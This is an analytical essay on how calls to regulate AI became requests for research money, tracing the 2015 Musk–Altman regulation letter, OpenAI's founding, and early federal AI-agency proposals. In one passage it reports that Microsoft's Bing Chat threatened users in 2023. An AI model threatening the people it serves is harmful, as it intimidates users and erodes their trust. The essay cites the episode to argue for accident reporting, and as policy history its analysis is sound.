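# When industry calls for regulation become calls for research funding

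## What a call for regulation asks for, and how it can turn into a request for research

People who build or study a new technology sometimes warn that it is dangerous and ask the government to regulate it. Sometimes the government funds research instead and appoints no regulator, and sometimes the people who wanted rules end up asking for research themselves. In artificial intelligence (AI), the examples date from a 2015 letter asking the US government to regulate the field to calls in 2026 to pace its development. Similar questions arose over recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists splice together from different organisms), nanotechnology (engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre) and greenhouse gases.

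Observers disagree about why a call for regulation becomes a request for research. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more evidence to delay regulation, and they worry that the same demand could stall AI policy. A more charitable explanation is that nobody yet knew enough to write a sensible rule. Either explanation can be true in a given case. Public statements seldom show which one is, because a call for a regulator and a call for a research fund can begin with the same warning.

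### What a regulator can do that a research programme cannot

A regulatory agency can refuse a licence, send inspectors, order work to stop and fine those who disobey, whether or not they agreed to be regulated. Oversight is *binding* when rules backed by law give a public body powers like these. A research programme pays for studies, tools, technical standards or computing. If its scientists discover that a product is dangerous and publish the finding, the manufacturer can still keep selling it. A *research ask* is a request for such a programme, whether funded by government or industry.

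In the United States, a regulator needs a statute that gives it the power in question. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which governs how federal agencies make and enforce rules, an agency may impose a sanction or issue a substantive rule only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". An agency whose statute tells it only to study a technology therefore cannot start licensing it, even if a study finds problems with it.

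A federal research programme needs an appropriation, which is also an act of Congress, but one that permits spending for a stated purpose. The money brings some control, since an agency can attach safety conditions to a grant and withdraw it from a laboratory that breaks them. But those conditions bind only grant recipients, so a company that pays for its own work can ignore them.

### Three ways a request can change

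Suppose that the makers of heavy delivery drones have told Congress that their machines could kill people on the ground.

In a *replacement*, someone drops the request for binding oversight and asks for research instead. For example, the drone makers call for a licensing office in January, but by December they call only for a drone safety institute. In a *postponement*, the parties accept binding oversight in principle but put it off until research is done, as when a senator agrees that heavy drones need licences but proposes that no agency write the rules before a five-year study ends. In *partial survival*, a proposal contains both oversight and research, but only the research passes. For example, a bill creates a licensing office and a research centre, but the version the president signs creates only the centre.

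The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. If the five-year study ends and nobody writes the rules, the senator's postponement has in effect become a replacement. A *trigger* guards against this. It is a finding or a date, stated in advance, that obliges someone to act.

### Five questions to ask of any request

1. Who is bound?
2. Who decides?
3. Can they stop anyone?
4. What is the trigger?
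5. Who controls the research money?

The drone makers could write either of two letters. In the first, they ask Congress for a Drone Safety Office. Nobody could fly a drone heavier than 25 kilograms without a licence from the office, which could also inspect factories, ground any model that failed a published crash test, and spend part of its fees on research it chose. In the second, they ask for $200 million over five years for a Drone Safety Research Fund, with a board of university and company engineers to choose the projects and publish advice on good practice.

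| Question | Licensing office | Research fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Everyone who makes or flies a heavy drone | Grant recipients only, by the terms of their grants |
| Who decides? | The office | A board on which the makers sit |
| Can they stop anyone? | Yes, by refusing a licence or grounding a model | No, though they can end a grant |
| What is the trigger? | A weight above 25 kilograms; a failed crash test | None |
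| Who controls the research money? | The office | The same board |

The fund might still do a lot of good, because somebody has to design the crash test, and an office that opened tomorrow might not have one worth using. Congress could also write into law that if the funded tests find more than a stated rate of failures, the aviation regulator must ground heavy drones until the makers fix them. The request would then delay regulation but specify what result triggers it. Without that clause, nobody would have a duty to act even if the engineers proved that the drones are lethal.

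### Why research is easier to agree on

A licensing office gives every future licensee a reason to lobby against it, or at least over its details, while the public that would benefit is large and mostly not paying attention. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) restates the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that firms with concentrated stakes have stronger incentives to influence rules than scattered consumers do. A research fund reverses these incentives. The laboratories that hope for grants are few and well organised, each taxpayer pays little, and no firm has to change what it does. Legislators also get to announce a sum of money and a date.

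Carol Weiss, a scholar of how governments use social research, described some of this in a 1979 article. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she observed that agencies sometimes use research to deflect criticism, and that funding a lot of it wins them academic supporters who defend the agency when Congress reviews its budget. None of this requires bad faith, and the supporters may be right that the work deserves the money.

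Weiss also thought that most studies have no visible effect on policy. For commissioned research to change a decision, Weiss explained, there must be, among other things, a well-defined decision to make, people with the responsibility and jurisdiction to make it, and a clear finding that reaches them while they are deciding and does not offend strong political interests. The article concerned social science, and a crash test may well give clearer results than a survey. But the condition about jurisdiction still matters here, because legislators who fund research in place of a regulator may leave nobody with the authority to act on the findings.

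### The argument for studying first

The serious case for research before rules starts from a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology can be controlled in its early stages, but people then know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The harms are hard to know early because many effects appear only when people use a technology widely and rearrange their lives around it. By then companies have sunk capital into it, and workers and customers depend on it, so any attempt at control meets organised resistance.

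People who favour doing research before regulating can take this as support. A rule written in ignorance may forbid something harmless and miss the real hazard, and research might supply the missing knowledge while change is still easy. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that government should depart from existing regulation only once people understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems.

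The same premises can also support early oversight. Study takes up the years when control is easy, and those years pass whether or not the study succeeds. The uncertainty may also favour the developers in the meantime. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how the dilemma has worked out in practice, recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic estimate, and the fleet takes too much.

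So the dilemma gives no reason to prefer either letter. Collingridge's remedies are more useful here, though Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma tend to neglect them. Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer choices whose mistakes are easy to correct, and to watch for entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to change. He also distrusted experts who work for the large organisations that commission them, because he thought their advice was too optimistic. Applied to policy, his advice favours modest early rules that a legislature can reverse, together with research that the developers do not run.

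Casper and colleagues reach a similar position by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register a system, document its risks or report accidents. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive limits but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, since the developers hold much of the evidence. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023; Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. The argument is strong where outsiders cannot do the research without the company's records, but weaker on the burden the rules would impose. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, which may be right, but their fifteen proposals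 also include independent risk assessments of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and those assessments would require more than paperwork.

The danger of waiting depends on the hazard. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but less disabling than Collingridge's starkest wording implies. Regulators of car exhaust and similar pollutants started late but caught up because the physical mechanisms were familiar, although advocates of control often lost the first dispute or two. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers could build layers of protection into a limited number of standardised systems or sites. The record is poorer where the mechanism of harm is new, where it depends on how people respond, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities, which describes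 general-purpose AI fairly well. Catching up also works only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet that the opportunity to make policy early matters, and that evidence should include prediction and analysis as well as harm that has already happened.

### Telling strategy from honest doubt

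The word "industry" is too coarse to describe who makes these calls. The first call for regulation often comes from university scientists, officials or campaigners, and executives join later or not at all. If scientists ask for a regulator and a committee of legislators turns the request into a research budget, no company has weakened the request, and the scientists may even be the ones who benefit. Casper and colleagues are suspicious of calls for more evidence, but they warn against treating the people who make them as a single camp. Some people hold both a university post and a stake in a company.

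The usual accusation is *regulatory capture*, in which policy ends up serving the regulated industry at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Stigler's claim that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry", and adds that fast innovation, concentrated resources and an industry that knows more than its regulator all increase the risk. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation that, in law or in application, is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should offer an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry pursued the move effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable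 part of it. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard will miss some real cases. A firm that gets a research fund where it might have had a regulator has benefited, but by their standard the benefit alone does not prove capture.

The accusation can also be made against either of the drone makers' letters. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against having a central AI regulator because of the risk of capture. Carpenter and Moss resist that conclusion because they think most capture is weak, meaning that it makes regulation worse but still leaves the public better off than having no regulation would.

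Of the four kinds of evidence that help separate strategy from sincere uncertainty, internal documents are the most direct. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* describes sugar industry papers from 1959 to 1971 which revealed that the industry had paid for research on a tooth decay vaccine and plaque-dissolving enzymes, which drew attention away from measures to cut sugar consumption. But documents can mislead readers about results. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new federal railroad commission alone, because it satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Later writers cited the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and doesn't show what the commission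 then did.

A stated trigger is easier to check, because it should appear in the proposal itself. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Its last milestone was a blueprint matching candidate policies to different conditions in society. That is a step towards a trigger, but it names no finding that would prompt regulation and obliges nobody to act. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague". They also report that five of the seventeen authors had company affiliations that the article at first left out and later acknowledged only in general terms. The omission was a failure of disclosure, but it does not show that any of the seventeen wanted delay.

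Who controls the money matters even when the science is good. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 works on corporate influence over science and found that all eight industries covered, from gambling to pharmaceuticals, had funded what it calls "safe" research. Such studies can be methodologically sound, because the funder protects itself by choosing the question. After their 1954 research pledge, for example, tobacco companies paid for work on other possible causes of cancer. Peer review will not catch this, so it is important to find out who picks the projects and whether the funder can stop one or block publication of its results.

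The last test is how people respond to the results. A sincere doubter can say beforehand what finding would change their mind, and then accept it. Legg and colleagues describe companies that demanded animal studies when the human evidence was bad for them, and human evidence when the animal studies were. Tobacco companies promoted a rule that would have dismissed any hazard that did not at least double a person's risk, when second-hand smoke was estimated to increase the risk of lung cancer by about 20 per cent and of heart disease by about 30 per cent. These are especially clear examples of strategy, but Legg and colleagues looked for literature on the methods companies use to influence science, so their review cannot show how often a company pays for research because it wants to know the answer.

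## The 2015 letter asking the US government to regulate AI, and the research lab that came instead

In March 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, to help write an open letter to the US government about AI. They worked that spring on a letter calling for regulation, but no record of its release has come to light. In December they announced OpenAI, a non-profit research laboratory with $1 billion in pledged funding.

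Many of Musk and Altman's early emails became public through litigation after the two men fell out. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, and a later version of the dispute went before a federal jury in April 2026. The emails are good evidence, but the continuous account of the letter comes mainly from Musk's complaint, in which he was trying to show that Altman had broken promises to him. That account contains at least one serious mistake.

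### Musk asks for oversight and pays for research

Musk's concern dated from 2012, when he met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London AI company DeepMind. According to Hao (2025), an excerpt from the book *Empire of AI*, Hassabis suggested that AI more capable than people could threaten humanity, and Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. Google bought the company in 2014, after Musk tried to arrange a rival purchase. That October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and called for regulatory oversight, without offering a detailed plan.

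The next public step was a request for research. On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before to reduce large risks from technology, announced that leading AI researchers had signed an open letter (date from Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends more research on making AI systems do what people want them to do. The letter doesn't mention regulation, and it mentions law only as one of the academic fields that might contribute. Hassabis and two other founders of DeepMind signed it, as did the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, a research director at Google, and Musk. The letter bound nobody, so it would have been easy for a developer to sign.

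Four days after the announcement, Musk gave the Institute $10 million for research grants. He explained in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) that he agreed with leading researchers who were calling AI safety important. Most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), a research centre on existential risk that Musk advised.

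Musk called for oversight in October and paid for research in January, but I think it is wrong, or at least premature, to read this as a first case of softening. The Institute's letter asked for research from the beginning, so there was no earlier demand to drop, and Musk kept asking for regulation after he made the gift. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) reproduces what appears to be a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describing a one-to-one meeting with President Barack Obama in May 2015. Musk explained the risk and suggested regulating AI. "Obama got it," he recalled, but he concluded that the president would not do anything about it.

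In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) gives much the same account of the meeting and adds that "regulation never came". This is weak corroboration because Musk is the source of both versions, and the complaint quotes a phrase about his dinner discussions on AI safety that closely matches the biography's. Neither account explains what kind of regulation he proposed.

### Altman's five points

Altman made his own public call for regulation in a two-part blog post. In the first part, dated 25 February 2015, he described superhuman machine intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published in early March, he argued that the US government and all others should regulate the development of such AI. He generally thought governments over-regulated technology, but made an exception where human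 survival was in question. Because he believed the US government had lost the trust of technology companies, he wrote, "We'd need a new agency to do this."

He then listed what regulation should do:

1. **Observe progress.** Officials would look around the world for groups that were training such a system or already getting significant help from one. Companies working on it would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how.
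2. **Require safeguards during development.** Past a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work only on computers with no outside network connection, have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and let third parties review parts of the code.
3. **Put rules into the first superhuman system.** It must not harm humanity directly or indirectly. It should detect other such systems under development but take no action against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
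4. **Fund research and development.** The money would go to groups that complied with the other rules, and especially to those working on safety.
5. **Plan for the longer term.** Governments would need a framework for a safe and happy future alongside such machines, though Altman thought this could wait.

Research money was therefore in the proposal from the start, not only in the fourth point. Altman wrote that the safeguards in the second point, if they were possible at all, would take "a huge amount of technical research and development", almost entirely separate from the work companies were already doing to build AI. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of the third point. Two of his binding requirements thus depended on inventions that did not exist, which is a legitimate reason to argue for research first.

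The first point, a duty to report, didn't depend on a scientific breakthrough. A company can already show an official what its system does, so reporting could have started as soon as Congress created someone to report to. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the first point was a process rule, while the second and third were substantive limits. Ignorance was a fair reason to delay the limits but a poor reason to delay the reporting.

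The fourth point also limited the money to groups that complied with the rules, so the condition depended on having a regulator. Altman expected most venture capital firms and large companies to avoid breaking major laws, and he thought regulation would therefore affect what got built by affecting what got funded.

The post gave little detail about how an agency would work. Altman did not define the checkpoint, name a penalty or explain how the agency would stop a company that ignored it. He acknowledged that critics would call the proposals "not nearly specific enough", agreed with them, and said he meant to start a conversation. He also doubted that the safeguards would work against anything except accidental errors. He wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" while hindering innovation as little as possible, which raises the question of who would sort developers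 into the two groups. Still, he was asking for binding oversight of private developers.

### The draft letter and DeepMind's ethics board

Later in March, according to Musk, Altman asked him whether he would be interested in drafting an open letter to the US government about AI. They began preparing one and approached influential people in technology and AI about signing it.

In April, DeepMind's Hassabis wrote to Musk that several sources had told him Musk was drafting a letter to the president calling for AI regulation. Musk replied that regulation done well "may very well accelerate AI in the long term". He argued that without the public comfort that oversight provides, an AI might cause great harm and the authorities could then ban AI research as too dangerous.

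This argument appeals to the developer's own interest, since a company accepts some rules now to reduce the risk of a ban later. It explains how somebody could sincerely want both a regulator and a growing industry. It also leaves some doubt about how strong the regulator would have to be, because nominal supervision can satisfy the public too, as Olney's railroad letter suggested. I would not make too much of the resemblance, because Musk was writing to the head of an AI company and had good reason to choose the argument most likely to persuade him.

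Five days after writing to Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of the Google DeepMind AI Ethics Board, which the two companies had promised when Google bought DeepMind. They asked Musk, among others, to join, and he offered SpaceX's premises in California for the meeting. After attending, he decided the board was "a façade to try to slow down any regulation of AI".

That accusation needs more support than the complaint offers. Google had already promised the board, and Hassabis had been warning Musk about AI since 2012, so he had reasons to convene it unrelated to the letter. The five-day interval is suggestive, but no other document in the case, as described here, connects the two events. Musk had also tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and by 2024 he had his own AI company. A narrower criticism still holds. Even a sincere ethics board at one company could not have bound that company's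 competitors, so it was no substitute for the regulation the letter was supposed to request.

### How the letter came to wait

On the evening of 25 May, Altman emailed Musk a different idea. The email appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes correspondence from court records. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation," he added. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably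 worth a conversation.

The email does not withdraw the call for regulation, but it gives regulation a smaller role. In the March post, Altman had wanted government to influence who built the first superhuman system and under what constraints. If the main danger was that Google would build it first, a rival laboratory could address that directly. Altman could start a laboratory himself, while a new agency would have required Congress to act.

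In early June, Altman said at a conference held by Airbnb that if he were Obama, he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to research and development on AI safety. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, pointed out that this was about ten thousand times the size of the Future of Life Institute's grant programme. The remark is weak evidence that Altman had changed his mind since March, when his advice to government began with an agency. His March post had also asked for research funding, and he made the June remark on stage, in an interview where he also joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

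The email of 24 June is much stronger evidence. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* gives all five of its numbered points, the first four of which concern the laboratory. The lab's mission would be to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. Altman, Musk and three others would govern it, and Altman hoped Musk would visit about once a month or at least support it publicly.

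The fifth point was about what Altman called "the regulation letter". He thought it should "wait for this to get going". He could then release it with a message saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory, and he suspected more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

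Altman proposed the delay and Musk accepted it. No official had asked for it, and the emails contain no mention of pressure from another company. The delay was also odd because Altman was waiting for an organisation to exist rather than for research to finish. He set no date and didn't define what would count as getting going, and nobody was obliged to publish the letter once the laboratory opened.

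Altman could have let the letter drop without mentioning it, but he described in private how he would release it, which is some evidence of sincerity. There was also a reasonable tactical case for waiting, because a request for regulation may carry more weight from people whom the rules would bind than from two investors. But his plan would have made the letter part of the publicity for a new laboratory, whose founders would be advising government on rules for their own field.

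Altman's promise to support all regulation is harder to interpret because he was trying to recruit Musk, who favoured regulation and would have liked to hear such a promise. Hao reports that Musk later said Altman had mirrored his views to win his trust. But Musk was speaking in hindsight and as a litigant, and his account fits badly with his reply to Altman, which accepted the delay along with everything else. In the narrative of his complaint, Musk quotes Altman's points about the laboratory's mission and ownership, then his own "Agree on all", but leaves out the point about the letter. He attached the email as an exhibit, but someone who read only the narrative would not learn that he had agreed to the delay.

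The meeting with Obama suggests a less calculating motive. If Musk came away believing that the president would do nothing, an open letter to the government may have seemed a waste of time. This is plausible, but the biography gives only the month of the meeting, so it could have been before or after Altman proposed the laboratory on 25 May.

The status of the draft is a little uncertain. In *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a catalogue of evidence from the 2026 trial, Hayden Field, a reporter at the news site The Verge, takes the June email to imply that the laboratory was going to write a letter about regulation. The complaint supports a different reading, in which Altman and Musk already had some kind of draft by the spring and Altman meant to publish it himself. Altman's wording in June favours the second reading, since he wrote about releasing the letter, not writing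 it.

The text of the letter is missing. Field's list of the exhibits released on 29 April 2026 includes the June email but no draft. The closest thing to an account of the letter's contents is Hassabis's second-hand description of it as a letter to the president calling for regulation. The March post is a reasonable guide to what Altman might have wanted in it, but we cannot tell whether the letter asked for an agency, or whether anyone weakened the wording between March and June. The emails show that the letter was postponed but not that it was reworded, so they don't support a claim that the two men rewrote a call for regulation as a call for research.

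### Two different open letters

In his complaint, Musk states that "the Open Letter" appeared on 28 October 2015, signed by more than eleven thousand people, including himself, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. If this were right, the delay would have lasted only four months, and the government would have received a mass petition for regulation before OpenAI opened.

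It is almost certainly wrong. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the research letter, which Musk, Hawking and Wozniak all signed, gives a publication date of 28 October 2015 and a total of 11,251 signatures. But the Institute had announced that letter in January, about two months before Altman approached Musk, and it kept collecting signatures afterward. It had nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine* reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), according to the editor's note.

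The October date probably reflects when someone posted or updated the web page. The page for the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) has the same problem, giving a publication date of 9 February 2016 although the organisers announced the letter at a conference on 28 July 2015. The most likely explanation for the complaint is that whoever drafted it looked for the 2015 open letter, found the wrong one and copied its details.

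The complaint mistakenly describes more than eleven thousand signatories as having asked for regulation, when they asked for research. Anyone who relied on it would overestimate public support for regulating AI in 2015 and also conclude that Altman had carried out the plan in his June email.

The complaint is imprecise about dates elsewhere too. It says Google promised an ethics board two years before April 2015, at the time of an acquisition, but it dates that acquisition to January 2014. Its quotations are more accurate. The passages from the May and June emails match the published versions almost word for word, with one "anyway" missing from the May passage. It therefore seems reasonable to accept that Musk sent Hassabis the reply it quotes, but to treat the links it draws between events, such as the one between the letter and the ethics board, as an advocate's interpretation.

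### The laboratory and its billion dollars

In October Altman asked Musk to start with a commitment of $100 million, according to Field. He also suggested a "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" for the release of anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first two members. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. By 20 November Altman was planning bylaws that would require the consent of the laboratory's board of directors before it released technology that could compromise the safety of humanity.

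These arrangements partly resembled what the March post had proposed. The post had called for outside reviewers and human approval at certain points, and the laboratory would have a board that could say no. But in March Altman wanted a public agency to check developers, while in November the developers would choose who checked them.

Musk set the size of the pledge. Greg Brockman, who was to be the laboratory's chief technology officer, sent him a draft announcement, and Musk replied on 22 November that they needed a figure much bigger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he wrote, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

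OpenAI launched publicly on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its announcement named several backers, put their combined commitment at $1 billion, and said OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Even allowing for that caveat, later gifts fell far short of the commitment. Musk says he contributed over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, and more than $44 million in all by September 2020. Days after he sued, OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. On those figures, the non-profit received about $135 million, or between a seventh and an eighth of the $1 billion.

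The shortfall illustrates a weakness of private research money as a safety measure. No public body had a claim on the missing $865 million or so, and the donors could argue among themselves about the purpose of the money they did give. Musk may still have meant his promise when he made it. Donors can have good reasons for not completing a pledge, and by 2018 he had left the board after a dispute over who would control the organisation.

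In March Altman had called for research on how to make safeguards work, which he separated from building more capable AI. OpenAI's founders set out to do both. The announcement gave its goal as advancing "digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", and the aim in the June email was to create the first general AI. Musk's grants to the Future of Life Institute had paid for safety and policy research of the kind the March post called for. OpenAI added another competitor to the race that had worried him. Musk and Altman argued that a non-profit competitor would make the race safer, and they may have believed it, but starting one was a much bigger gamble than giving a research grant.

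### The March post and the December launch compared

The five questions bring out how much changed between Altman's proposal and the organisation that he and Musk created.

| Question | Altman's post, March 2015 | OpenAI's launch, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Anyone developing superhuman machine intelligence in the United States, and elsewhere if other governments followed | OpenAI alone, through its charter and its own rules |
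| Who decides? | A new government agency | A private board, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs |
| Can they stop anyone? | By implication, since developers would have to meet requirements; Altman named no licence or penalty | They could hold back OpenAI's own technology, but nobody else's |
| What is the trigger? | A "certain checkpoint", which Altman left undefined | None |
| Who controls the research money? | Government, paying groups that comply | The donors and the board |

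Altman's proposal, in the left-hand column, is weaker than it could have been. It stated no penalties and didn't define its checkpoint, so the agency might have done little more than observe. The proposal still does better on the first two questions, because it applied to everyone in the field and left the decisions to a public body. OpenAI's board had a clearer power to stop something, but only within OpenAI, and the founders chose its members.

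The case does not fit neatly into any of the three ways a request can change. Altman postponed the letter in June. When it still had not appeared after OpenAI opened, the postponement began to have the same effect as replacing it, although there is no evidence that either man decided to abandon it. OpenAI's founders also raised private money and did the research themselves instead of making the usual request for a government grant, so no official had to choose between a regulator and a laboratory.

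The more likely loss from the delay was a signed statement of which rules OpenAI's founders would accept, made before OpenAI had anything to sell. Outsiders could have compared it with the founders' later positions. It is hard to argue that the delay also kept the United States from getting a regulator, which would have been a larger loss. Obama could not have created a licensing agency without Congress, and federal officials produced their own reports on AI in 2016 anyway. Altman returned to the subject in 2023, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

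That loss came early, when, according to Collingridge, control is easiest. In 2015 the founders had no customers or outside shareholders, and a strict rule would have burdened them very little. According to OpenAI's timeline (2024), they had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and that summer they began planning a for-profit company to raise the money.

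## How Washington answered proposals for an AI agency, 2014 to 2020

When Altman put off his letter to the government in June 2015, two designs for a federal AI body were already public. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had published one in September 2014. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in private practice, had posted a draft of a stronger one at the end of May 2015. Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer, sketched a third in March 2016. None of the three worked for an AI developer. By January 2021 the federal government had created none of the agencies they proposed, but Congress had authorised about $6.3 billion for AI research.

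### Three designs for an agency

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), Calo worried that officials did not understand the machines they regulated. He recalled that when Toyota drivers complained of cars accelerating by themselves, the federal car safety agency could not analyze the software and had to ask NASA for help. Nevada's first driverless car law defined autonomous vehicles so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal it. Calo wanted a small commission of engineers and lawyers to advise agencies, legislators and courts.

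The first task on Calo's list was to channel federal money into basic robotics research. The commission would write no rules, "at least not in any initial incarnation", and his Brookings paper called it "deeply inadvisable" to create a full enforcement body so early. He wanted the beginnings of an agency that could regulate later, so the proposal came close to postponing regulation, though it set no condition for when regulation would start. Critics objected from opposite sides. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that an advisory body would stay advisory, while Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) pointed to federal research and coordination programmes that Calo had not mentioned.

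Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban the rest. Companies would have a reason to seek certificates because of what would happen in court without one:

1. The developer tests its system in a closed environment under the agency's rules, perhaps on computers with no network connection. Strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even if it was careful, does not apply to these tests.
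2. The developer applies for a certificate and hands over the complete source code, the test results and anything else that bears on safety. The agency runs its own tests and judges the system against published standards, such as the risk of physical harm and the means of keeping people in control.
3. If a certified system later hurts someone, the victim must prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation.
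4. If an uncertified system hurts someone, its developers, distributors, sellers and operators are all strictly liable. The victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, who must then pursue the others for their shares.
5. If someone modifies a certified system beyond what the certificate covers, the protection ends at that point in the chain, and a court decides where the point was.

To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a system is likely to do $10 million of harm a year, and victims could prove negligence for a fifth of it. The maker would expect to pay $2 million a year with a certificate and $10 million without, so certification would be worth up to $8 million a year. The fourth step adds pressure from customers, because a hospital that might have to pay for a bankrupt developer's mistakes has good reason to refuse an uncertified product.

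The incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A firm with $100 million loses no more from a billion-dollar disaster than from a $100 million one. Scherer accepted that drug-style approval might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) took up half of his idea in a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms. The bill would still leave the problem of firms that cannot pay.

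Scherer also described a milder alternative, in which a government body would subsidise AI safety research and courts would penalise developers who ignored the results. The penalties would have given companies a reason to act on the findings.

Tutt's design was the toughest. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), he proposed an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. The new agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they were and leave the great majority alone. It could forbid developers to sell the most complex and dangerous algorithms until they had shown that these were safe and effective for their intended use.

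One of Tutt's sample standards was for self-driving cars. The developer would have to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its car had fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he based on American driving in 2012. On the usual statistical assumptions, a car that never had a fatal accident would need to drive about 265 million miles to pass. Developers would have to pay for that much testing, or invent a better method and persuade the agency to accept it.

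The history of drug regulation is an argument against studying first and regulating later. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Tutt drew a grimmer lesson from the same history. Congress authorised the FDA to review drugs before sale only after a manufacturer killed more than a hundred people, most of them children, in 1937 with an untested medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid. Tutt hoped that AI could get its regulator without the deaths. The analogy is weaker for an AI system with no single intended use, because the agency would have to decide which uses to test.

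### The White House consults, and funds research

In June 2016 the White House science office asked the public for comments on AI and received 161. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published that October, reported a general consensus among the commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time". The commenters wanted agencies to adapt existing rules instead.

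The council's summary is poor evidence that industry dissuaded officials from creating a regulator, because the council did not separate companies' views from those of other commenters. It is better evidence that industry wanted research funding, since business leaders, technologists and economists all asked for more government investment in AI research at the council's workshops and other public events.

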